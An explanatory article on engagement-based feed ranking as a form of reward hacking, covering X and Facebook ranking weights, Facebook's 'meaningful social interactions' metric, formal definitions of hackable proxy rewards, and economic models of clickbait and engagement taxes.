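# Reward hacking of engagement metrics in feed ranking, and civility measures as replacement targets

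## How a feed is ranked and what reward hacking means there

Social media services such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) show each user a feed, a running list of posts. In feed ranking, software chooses and orders those posts by a computed score. On almost every large service, the score is based mainly on engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want from it, which might be enjoyment, accurate news, or public conversation without abuse.

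In machine learning, reward hacking means that a system raises its proxy metric in ways that fail to serve the real aim, or that damage it. Critics of social media make a similar complaint about feeds, that ranking by engagement promotes hostile and misleading posts because people react to them. Some researchers have therefore proposed using other measures in the score, such as an automated rating of a post's civility, or approval from people on both sides of a political divide. Whether these replacements are safer to optimise depends a good deal on how the ranking system works.

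### From thousands of posts to one list

When a user opens the app, the service cannot examine every post, so it starts with a quick search for candidates. The search can be rough because the ordering comes later. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this step as narrowing all the posts to a few hundred. X says the candidates for its "For You" feed are either posts by accounts the user follows or posts that a model retrieves from the rest of the site.

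Next, a machine-learned model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. In Narayanan's summary, the model bases these estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Most of the information comes from records of past behaviour.

Then the ranker multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score(user, post) = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

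The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at the company set the weights. Actions that signal displeasure, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, carry negative weights. The post with the highest score goes on top, after some adjustments to stop one author from filling the page.

In August 2026, X published much of the code behind its feed, including the parameters that weigh the signals, but held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, 2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, describes about sixty predictions per post and gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. This is not a strong source, but The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What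 Gets Reach* (2026) gives the same three positive figures. According to JOPR, the system scores a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, and a stranger's post keeps 75%.

Those weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim that circulated after people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. At X's settings, a 0.01% chance of a report lowers a post's score about as much as a 5% chance of a like raises it.

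An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. Three posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed: a friend's photo of a new puppy, a local paper's notice about changed bus routes, and a stranger's post saying cyclists should keep off the main road. A like has weight 1 and a share has weight 2. A reply also starts at weight 1, but the company later raises it to 5, perhaps because someone argued that replies are a sign of real conversation.

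| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score at reply weight 1 | Score at reply weight 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puppy | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Bus routes | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Cyclists | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The cycling post moves from last place to first, overtaking the puppy post once the reply weight passes 2.75, even though the posts and the user haven't changed. The predictions may be perfectly accurate, and this user may really be five times as likely to reply to the cycling post as to either of the others. But the formula has no term for what the reply will contain, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

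### Why platforms rank by engagement anyway

A company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps a healthy public sphere, but a program can't choose individual posts from those goals alone. According to Narayanan, the industry settled on engagement because every post shown produces an immediate record of what the user did with it, which the program can use to decide what to show.

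Experiments also support this. Platforms have randomly given some users an engagement-ranked feed and others a chronological one, with the newest posts first. Users with the ranked feed are typically more likely to be active on a given day, by a single-digit percentage, and spend at least 10% more time on the service. When Meta switched some of its users to chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A 2018 Facebook test found a fall of only 3% after ten days, but its feed was not purely chronological, and the gap still seemed to be widening when the analysts wrote up the results. These effects are large for a business that sells advertising, which helps explain why appeals to bring back the chronological feed have had little success.

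The company's goal in these experiments is retention, getting people to keep coming back, and engagement is a means to it. The two usually move together, but they can diverge. For example, Narayanan reports that Facebook found extra notifications raised engagement in the short term and lowered it over a year.

YouTube ran into this problem early. Until 2012 it ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and the site filled up with clickbait, often with sexualised thumbnails. It then changed the proxy to expected watch time, so a video that someone abandoned after a minute counted for only one minute, however enticing its thumbnail. Clicks fell at first and retention later rose, so the change worked by the company's own standards. Watch time is still a proxy, because people can watch something for an hour and wish they hadn't.

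### Goodhart's law, and a stricter version of it

The general observation behind the YouTube story is Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once somebody makes it a target. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in 1975. A click says something about a video when nobody is selecting videos by their clicks. Once a ranker does select that way, it gathers up everything that attracts clicks for any reason at all, and the good videos have to share the top of the list with the merely clickable. (How quickly the measure degrades under strong optimisation is a statistical matter, which returns when civility scores themselves become the target.)

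As stated, the law is a rule of thumb. It doesn't tell anyone which measures will fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a complete rule for acting in every situation and a *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation. For a feed, a policy is a rule for what to show to whom. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward one can expect from policy π, and J₂(π) for the total proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there is any pair of policies π and π′ for which

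J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if even one switch from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the real outcome worse. If no such switch exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never makes the real outcome worse. In the invented example, if the user would on reflection rather see the puppy first, the score with a reply weight of 5 is hackable because it ranks the cycling post first.

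Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot. Its owner wants three rooms cleaned and values each at 1. If the owner rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the reward is an incomplete but safe proxy, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values the two rooms more. To be safe, the proxy must not omit rooms that are together worth more than any room it rewards. This condition is already hard for a feed to meet, because its score leaves out nearly everything about a post except people's immediate reactions.

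The main theorem, however, shows that an unhackable proxy must be either trivial or equivalent to the true reward if the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that the system can shift its probabilities of action a little in every direction. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless as a target, while an equivalent one ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem holds because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Each reward function can be pictured as an arrow in the space of these frequencies, pointing in the direction in which its total rises fastest. Unless the arrows for the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction, some small step increases one reward and decreases the other, and an open set leaves room to take that step. The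 result still applies when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best also contains an open set.

With a finite list of policies, the result reverses, and every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Both theorems assume finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

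Which case applies to a feed depends on its ranker. In an idealised model, a ranker that strictly sorts a finite stock of posts has finitely many possible behaviours, so a safe proxy exists in principle. A ranker that can vary the odds of showing each post, for instance to find out what a user might like, falls under the first theorem. I would not put much weight on the existence of a safe proxy in the finite case, because the proof gives no method for finding one and no reason to expect it to consist of clicks and replies.

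The definition is also very strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to reach it. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

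This second test suits feeds better because the chronological feed can serve as the reference policy. It also lets an experiment settle the question. Engagement ranking passes if the true aim is retention, since it beats the chronological feed on retention. But retention figures can't show whether it passes if the true aim is what users would endorse on reflection, or a less hostile public.

### Where the score and the aim come apart

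Some of the damage comes from the sorting itself, even when posters are honest and predictions are accurate. Narayanan gives the example of online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks on these out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success. It doesn't count the people who recoil and leave the page. Similarly, a publisher willing to invent things has more clickable headlines to choose from than one who sticks to the truth, so a ranker that picks the most clickable headlines will select a higher share of invented ones than the supply contains.

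Posters also learn what the score rewards and write for it, as publishers did with Facebook's point system for reactions and comments. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and people are more likely to finish very short videos. Narayanan suspects that this is why such videos continued to dominate the service after it removed its limit on length. If so, a better prediction model would not help, because people really do watch the short videos to the end.

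YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up votes and surveys, because viewing records were orders of magnitude more plentiful. Such records capture quick, automatic reactions far better than considered ones. Someone may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots, linger on an angry video, and regret it afterwards. A model that predicts this behaviour perfectly will show that person more angry videos.

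Finally, the company chooses the weights, and may choose badly. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a like had half the weight of a retweet and a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A reply therefore counted as much as 54 likes, compared with ten in X's weights of August 2026. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the prediction models have also changed.

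Companies test their weights by giving a new setting to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Narayanan points out that this method misses two kinds of harm. One is harm that builds up over six months, because most tests end sooner. The other is harm to society at large, because it also affects the comparison group. If a setting makes politics nastier, it does so even for users who never had the setting, and the difference between the groups can be zero.

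### Whether it is hacking if the company meant it

One can object that the company chose engagement ranking deliberately, so engagement isn't a proxy that someone specified by mistake. The company wants people to come back and knows that engagement ranking brings them back. On this view, the software does what its owner wants and the critics want something else, so calling this reward hacking misdescribes a conflict of interest as an engineering fault.

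Some evidence supports the objection. Facebook once surveyed users and trained a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". Narayanan recounts that the first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. Facebook seems to have knowingly accepted more objectionable content to keep people opening the app.

Still, the objection applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Clickbait hurt YouTube by YouTube's own standard, and Facebook's experiments mostly found that demoting posts with misleading or teasing headlines raised retention. In those cases the proxy failed to track the company's own goal, so "reward hacking" is the right description even if one accepts the company's motives. Hostile posts are a harder case, because demoting abusive or hyper-partisan material often reduces retention somewhat. Platforms demote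 a good deal of it anyway, partly out of principle and partly for fear of advertisers and regulators, which suggests that they too want more than retention.

Even where the objection holds, the formal definition still applies. Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions, and nothing in the mathematics requires the true one to belong to the firm. It could instead represent the users' considered judgement or the public interest, and one could then ask whether raising engagement lowers it. But anyone making that argument has to specify whose aim is at stake, and the remedy depends on the answer. A firm that has missed its own goal has every reason to adopt a better metric once someone shows it one, but a firm that is meeting its goal at other people's expense won't adopt even a well-designed civility score until users, advertisers or the law make the present arrangement cost it more.

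## Facebook's interaction score and how publishers adapted to it

In January 2018, Facebook gave its feed a new target, which it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said product managers would try to help people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos did less for people's well-being than contact with other people, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

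Little more than a year later, Facebook's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties had learned to raise MSI by provoking people. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents, many of which Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US authorities in 2021. Employees who disliked the change wrote many of the memos, so the record is selective, but it contains figures and decisions that outsiders could not have got otherwise.

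Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. Hagey and Horwitz describe a second motive in their Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares (posts that users pass on to their own friends) had declined through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. The data scientists who studied the decline never established its cause, though they suspected the growing volume of professional video. Facebook therefore also had a business reason to want more comments, and MSI was largely a count of comments and similar actions.

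### One point for a like, thirty for a comment

For CNN, Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported the scale that Facebook settled on for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same points for likes, reactions and comments, but put an RSVP at 30.

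Four significant comments earned 120 points and a hundred likes earned 100, so a post that started a small quarrel could outscore one that a hundred people enjoyed. The closeness multiplier limited this somewhat, since four such comments from strangers earned only 36 points. Here too, a furious comment counted as much as a friendly one, and sometimes more, because a comment had to be long enough to earn the 30 points. "You people are a disgrace to this country" met that requirement, but "Congratulations!" under a wedding photo was too short.

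Hagey and Horwitz describe a point system that Facebook used to measure its success, and Metz describes the weights of a metric on which the company refocused its feed. Neither report shows that the ranking formula used these points as weights, for example by multiplying the predicted chance of a comment by 30. A success metric adds up interactions that have already happened, so that engineers can tell whether a new version of the feed does better than the old one. The ranking formula works on predictions, and engineers tune it to raise the metric, so a large weight in the metric tends to produce a large weight in the formula. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* is about the ranking algorithm itself, and reports that the algorithm counted an emoji reaction as five likes from 2017 onwards, before MSI existed.

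Facebook had little more than a month to research the weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, which is presumably why the closeness multipliers exist. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The final scale still gave a significant reshare as many points as a significant comment.

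The surveys were also only one input. Analysts examined experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts the recipients would write. This helped the company learn what keeps people posting, which was its business problem, but it may have revealed little about what they find meaningful. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note on the weights didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on considerable research, that the company ran three tests before launch, and that likes, comments and shares had counted before, so the new metric was no "sea change".

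The change worked for a while by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz say time spent declined, as Facebook had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. They may be describing different measures. In India, the emphasis on MSI reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by the end of September 2018 Facebook had chosen eleven countries for a mixture of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

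Some users benefited. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to people than those from distant acquaintances. But Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed the benefits of seeing more from friends.

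### What publishers and parties did

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If all those comments counted as significant, a post would have needed 480,000 likes from similar people to match them. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled to find an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform", and listed junk science and gross images among the other things the new ranking favoured.

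BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and a story that makes people furious may attract both clicks and negative comments without either causing the other. The cause hardly matters, though, to a publisher deciding what to write next. The researcher predicted that some publishers would do the right thing and others would maximise profit in ways that harmed their readers' well-being.

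Political parties described the same pressure. Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team attributed a shift in its posts to the new algorithm, estimating that they had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit what did well on Facebook.

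The 80% is the party's own estimate, and politicians who run nasty campaigns have a reason to blame an algorithm. I still take it seriously, because these parties were admitting their own behaviour and asking Facebook to remove the incentive. Weaker evidence comes from Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose 43% over 15 months. The count began after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have made Spanish politics angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

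MSI was a proxy for closer relationships and greater well-being, and the Polish party found a way to raise it without improving either.

### Scoring a post by other people's arguments

Facebook's researchers traced much of the trouble to reshares. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning reshared posts seen by someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. The team later concentrated on downstream MSI, a part of the algorithm that raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

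An invented example shows how much such a term can change the ranking. Suppose the ranker uses the success metric's points as its weights and is choosing between two posts for a user called Ana. One is a friend's photo of a new kitchen. Ana has a 10% chance of leaving a significant comment on it, which is worth 0.10 × 30 = 3 points. The other is an alarming article about a vaccine. Ana has a 2% chance of leaving a significant comment on it (0.6 points) and a 5% chance of resharing it without text (0.25 points), so Ana's own actions give it only 0.85 points. But if she reshares it, the system predicts four significant comments from her friends, worth 120 points. A 5% chance of those comments adds 6 points, so the article ranks above the photo, by 6.85 to 3.

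Ana sees the article because her friends would argue about it, even though she would much rather talk about the kitchen. Such a rule rewards people for writing posts that get shared far beyond their original audience and start arguments among those who see them. The downstream formula isn't public, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists a related prediction in its description of ranking: how likely a user's friends are to comment on a post if the user shares it.

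In early tests, weakening downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. Facebook was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to Stepanov's April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

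This condition nearly ruled out the repair in advance, because the downstream term existed to find posts that would produce MSI. Removing it was likely to lower MSI, and the comments lost would include the hostile ones that Stepanov's team wanted to reduce. Facebook was therefore using the metric to judge a correction to that metric. A test against the original aim would have measured whether people felt closer to their friends or thought better of their feeds.

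In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the disadvantages of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He said of the earlier trouble, "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", which is a fair statement of Goodhart's law. Facebook took about two and a half years to act on this for political posts in general.

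### The price of an angry face

Facebook made each reaction worth five likes, whether it was "angry" or "love". An employee asked at the time whether this would put more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones in the feed. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

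Other reactions were ambiguous too. In December 2019, when all reactions still had equal weight, a Facebook employee noted that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Sometime in the following months, Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced internally that the value would go to zero. Metz found that the staff who proposed the new weights had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public, which hints at how Facebook chose the number.

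After the change, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. The evidence is thin because Nieman Lab gives no effect sizes and Facebook planned other changes for around the same date, including new weights for other reactions and a filter for deleted and single-character comments. If the analysts measured all the changes together, the new weight for the angry reaction may explain only part of the improvement.

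The success also doesn't carry over easily to comments. The angry reaction is already labeled as anger, so setting its weight to zero removes little else. Comments have no such label, so cutting the weight of all of them would lower the ranking of wedding photos that draw congratulations as well as posts that draw quarrels. Weighting comments differently requires software that can tell friendly ones from hostile ones, which is one reason for the interest in automated civility scores.

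### Why creators use tricks even when they also do good work

The complaints from BuzzFeed and the Polish party suggest a general mechanism, which Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, describe as a game. Several creators each make one post. Each decides how much to invest in quality, q, and how much to use tricks, g, such as an offensive tone or a sensational headline. Both attract engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks, and tricks are cheaper to produce. In the paper's simplest case:

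- engagement = q + g
- cost to the creator = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1
- benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the cost of tricks, t is the user's tolerance for them, and α is the user's benefit from a post with no effort in it. The user skips any post with a negative benefit, so the platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those whose benefit is at least zero. A creator whose post is shown gains 1, minus costs.

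With two creators, identical users, α = 1, t = 1 and tricks that take no effort (γ = 0), each creator adds tricks to raise engagement until the user is about to leave. This happens when the amount of tricks, g, equals q + 1, where q is quality. More tricks would drive the user away, and fewer would let the other creator win. A creator can then get further ahead only by raising quality, because each additional unit of quality allows one more unit of tricks.

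Neither creator can settle on one fixed level of quality, because the other would slightly exceed it. In equilibrium each picks q at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A post of quality q then wins with probability q and costs q, so every choice breaks even and nobody gains by changing. The paper's formulas give these averages for the post that the user sees:

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Engagement | Benefit to user |
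| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement produces posts as good as ranking by quality does, but the tricks in them cancel out everything the user would have gained. The user would do better with a random choice among posts that nobody had put any effort into. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds in general for identical users when α is positive. When users differ in tolerance, either engagement ranking or random choice can be better.

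The model also suggests that good posts will contain more tricks than bad ones, because a creator needs quality to make up for the tricks. This fits BuzzFeed, which ran a serious news operation alongside its lists. Immorlica and colleagues looked for the pattern in a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. They used the author's anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality, and found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. But likes are a poor measure of quality here, because an angry post may collect likes for its anger, which would produce the same correlation even if quality played no part.

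Surprisingly, making tricks harder lowers the quality of posts in the example. Raising γ, the effort that tricks require, from 0 to 0.2 lowers the average quality of the post shown from 0.67 to 0.39, and raising it to 0.5 lowers quality to 0.14. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator will put in more effort than that. Tricks still take less effort than quality as a way to win, so creators keep using them and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, because creators would then waste less effort on working out how to game them.

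That advice relies on the model's assumption that users know what a post is worth to them before they open it, and leave if its value is negative. In the model, only their leaving stops effortless tricks from multiplying without limit. The Facebook case makes this assumption doubtful, because the people who wrote furious comments under BuzzFeed's list didn't leave. If people will engage with posts that make them worse off, publishing the formula may make it easier to provoke them. The model also leaves out harm to anyone except the reader, so a post that readers enjoy counts as a success even if it damages an election.

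Even a platform that cares only about engagement can do better by ranking on quality. Immorlica and colleagues find cases in which this produces more total engagement than ranking by engagement, when users fall into enough distinct groups with widely different tolerance for tricks. Under engagement ranking, each creator then does best to aim at one group. This reduces the engagement a creator can win, so creators invest less in quality. But quality is hard to observe, and a platform would need something like user ratings to estimate it.

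### A tax on likes and shares

The wrong posts can rise in the ranking even if no creator adapts to it. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a feed in which the supply of news items is fixed and the problem comes from which readers respond. Each item reports a position on a factual question, and positions near the truth are the most common. Readers tend to click on items that take their side and appear high on the list. Some then "highlight" the item, meaning that they like or share it. The ranker counts each click as 1 and adds η for each highlight. The paper assumes that readers with extreme views highlight more often, and it cites a good deal of evidence for this from political news on Facebook.

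In the long run, the clicks that go to items at position y are roughly proportional to

(1 + η · μ(y)) · f(y),

where f(y) is the share of items at that position and μ(y) is how readily an item there attracts highlights. Suppose μ is 0.02 for a moderate item and 0.06 for an extreme one. If η is 0, the two items get equal traffic. If η is 100, the factors are 3 and 7, and the extreme item gets more than twice as much. In the paper's simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement rose as well, so a platform that wants engagement will choose a high η.

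The result depends on the assumption about extreme readers. If people of all views highlight equally often, a higher η draws traffic towards the truth, because most readers are near it. Germano and colleagues suggest that this is the case for entertainment and sport. The same weight on sharing could therefore be harmful for posts about vaccines but not for posts about football, which supports Facebook's decision to start its fixes with civic and health posts. However, readers in the model highlight only items close to their own opinions, so the model doesn't cover people who comment on BuzzFeed's list because they hate it.

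Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", under which the platform would pay a charge τ on every highlight. A platform that had been maximising engagement would then maximise

engagement − τ × (number of highlights).

The idea is the same as with a pollution tax. A regulator wouldn't have to decide what is true or write the ranking formula, and could tax political and health content while leaving entertainment untaxed. According to the paper, the platform's preferred η falls as τ rises.

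In the model as written, the tax works less smoothly than that. Every reader clicks on exactly one item, so total clicks equal the number of readers, N, whatever the ranking. Engagement is clicks plus highlights, and if H(η) is the number of highlights, the platform's payoff is

N + H(η) − τH(η) = N + (1 − τ) · H(η).

While the tax τ is below 1, the platform still gains from every extra highlight, so it keeps η as high as possible. Once τ is above 1, it wants η to be zero, which would end the use of likes and shares in ranking. For the platform to respond gradually, the model would need something it omits, such as readers who click less when the feed bores them. Germano and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that a platform might make up for a lower η by personalizing the feed more, which increases polarization in their model.

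### Whether the change divided anyone

Responding to the leaked documents, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No", and added that research showed certain partisan divisions had been growing for many decades, since long before Facebook. This is a good answer to the claim that the ranking change caused those divisions, but the company's researchers don't appear to have claimed that. They had written that the change gave publishers and political parties a reason to be more negative, which could be true even if most political division has older causes.

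Germano and colleagues tested whether the 2018 change added to division. They used Ipsos polls of 26,558 people in Italy from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after January 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, that share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users than among the others, though the difference was statistically significant only from the third month.

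They also estimated affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. It rose by 0.067 more among the internet users. They describe this in the text as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but their table gives a standard deviation of 0.57, which makes it a modest effect of about 0.12 standard deviations.

The American data come from six Pew Research Center surveys conducted between 2016 and 2019. They compare Facebook users with users of other social media. The share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users, depending on the statistical controls. One of the four estimates isn't significant even at the 10% level.

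The evidence fits the theory but doesn't establish it. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues used internet use as a proxy, though about 60% of Italians were on Facebook at the time. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and people who follow politics online may have reacted to it differently from people who follow it on television. The estimates grow slightly when the months before the election are dropped, but that can't remove the effects of its result. The American surveys came at irregular intervals, and only three preceded the change, which is too few to show convincingly that the two groups had been moving in parallel.

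Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election seem to be evidence against this. Researchers changed people's feeds for three months and found no measurable change in several political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that three months may be too short, and that changing the feeds of a small group does not show what happens when everyone's feed changes.

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) develops that reply into a general argument. Most research examines whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Clementson argues that ranking also rewards some messages over others, so people who post learn what will spread, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. If so, a short experiment could find no persuasion even while ranking was doing damage elsewhere. People switched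 to a chronological feed for three months would still read posts by parties and publishers that have spent years writing for the ranked one. The Polish party's negative posts would appear in both feeds.

Clementson's article is a commentary without measurements, and testing its argument requires evidence on how posters change over time. The longest record of that kind comes from the US Congress. Petrova's *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* describes how the political scientist Michael Kistner and colleagues analysed about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. Attacks on opponents drew disproportionately high engagement, and members' language became steadily more partisan from 2011 on, as his argument would predict. But it also became more partisan in the newsletters,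 which no algorithm ranks. Politicians may have carried over habits learned on social media, or they may have been becoming more partisan anyway, with the feeds only rewarding them for it.

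## Why replies and other engagement favour hostile posts

Attacks on political opponents attract engagement, but approving and objecting replies and shares all add to the same count. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the other political side drew more engagement on two of the largest platforms in the years before the 2020 US election. They lacked the data to tell who was engaging. The ranker was giving people what they liked if the engagement came from supporters, but showing them more of what they had objected to if much of it came from opponents.

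Replies are especially hard to interpret. A like takes one tap and usually signals approval, but people make the effort to reply both to congratulate a friend and to tell a stranger he is wrong. Mochon and Schwartz (2024) use the term "confrontation effect" for cases in which people engage more with posts that contradict their politics.

The ranking model learns from a user's replies what kinds of posts she replies to. It then predicts more replies to similar posts, and if replies carry a large weight, those posts move up her feed. She sees more of them and argues with some, and each argument is further evidence that she replies to such posts, so her objections lead the ranker to show her more of them.

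### How many likes a reply is worth

Twitter soon revised the 2023 weights that had made one reply worth 54 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which made one reply worth 27 likes. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, equal to 150 likes. A back-and-forth argument could therefore raise a post's ranking far more than a remark that nobody answered.

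Outsiders can't easily tell which weights were running in a given month. Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the weights need frequent adjustment, so Twitter stored them apart from the code and had to publish them separately. X's code release of May 2026 showed how the system was built but not its settings, according to *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Foreground Digital. The August release included the settings, which weighted a reply ten times as heavily as a like. Foreground Digital adds that, according to a comment in that code, the weights reflect both how often people take each action and how much X values it, so X doesn't necessarily value a reply ten times as much as a like.

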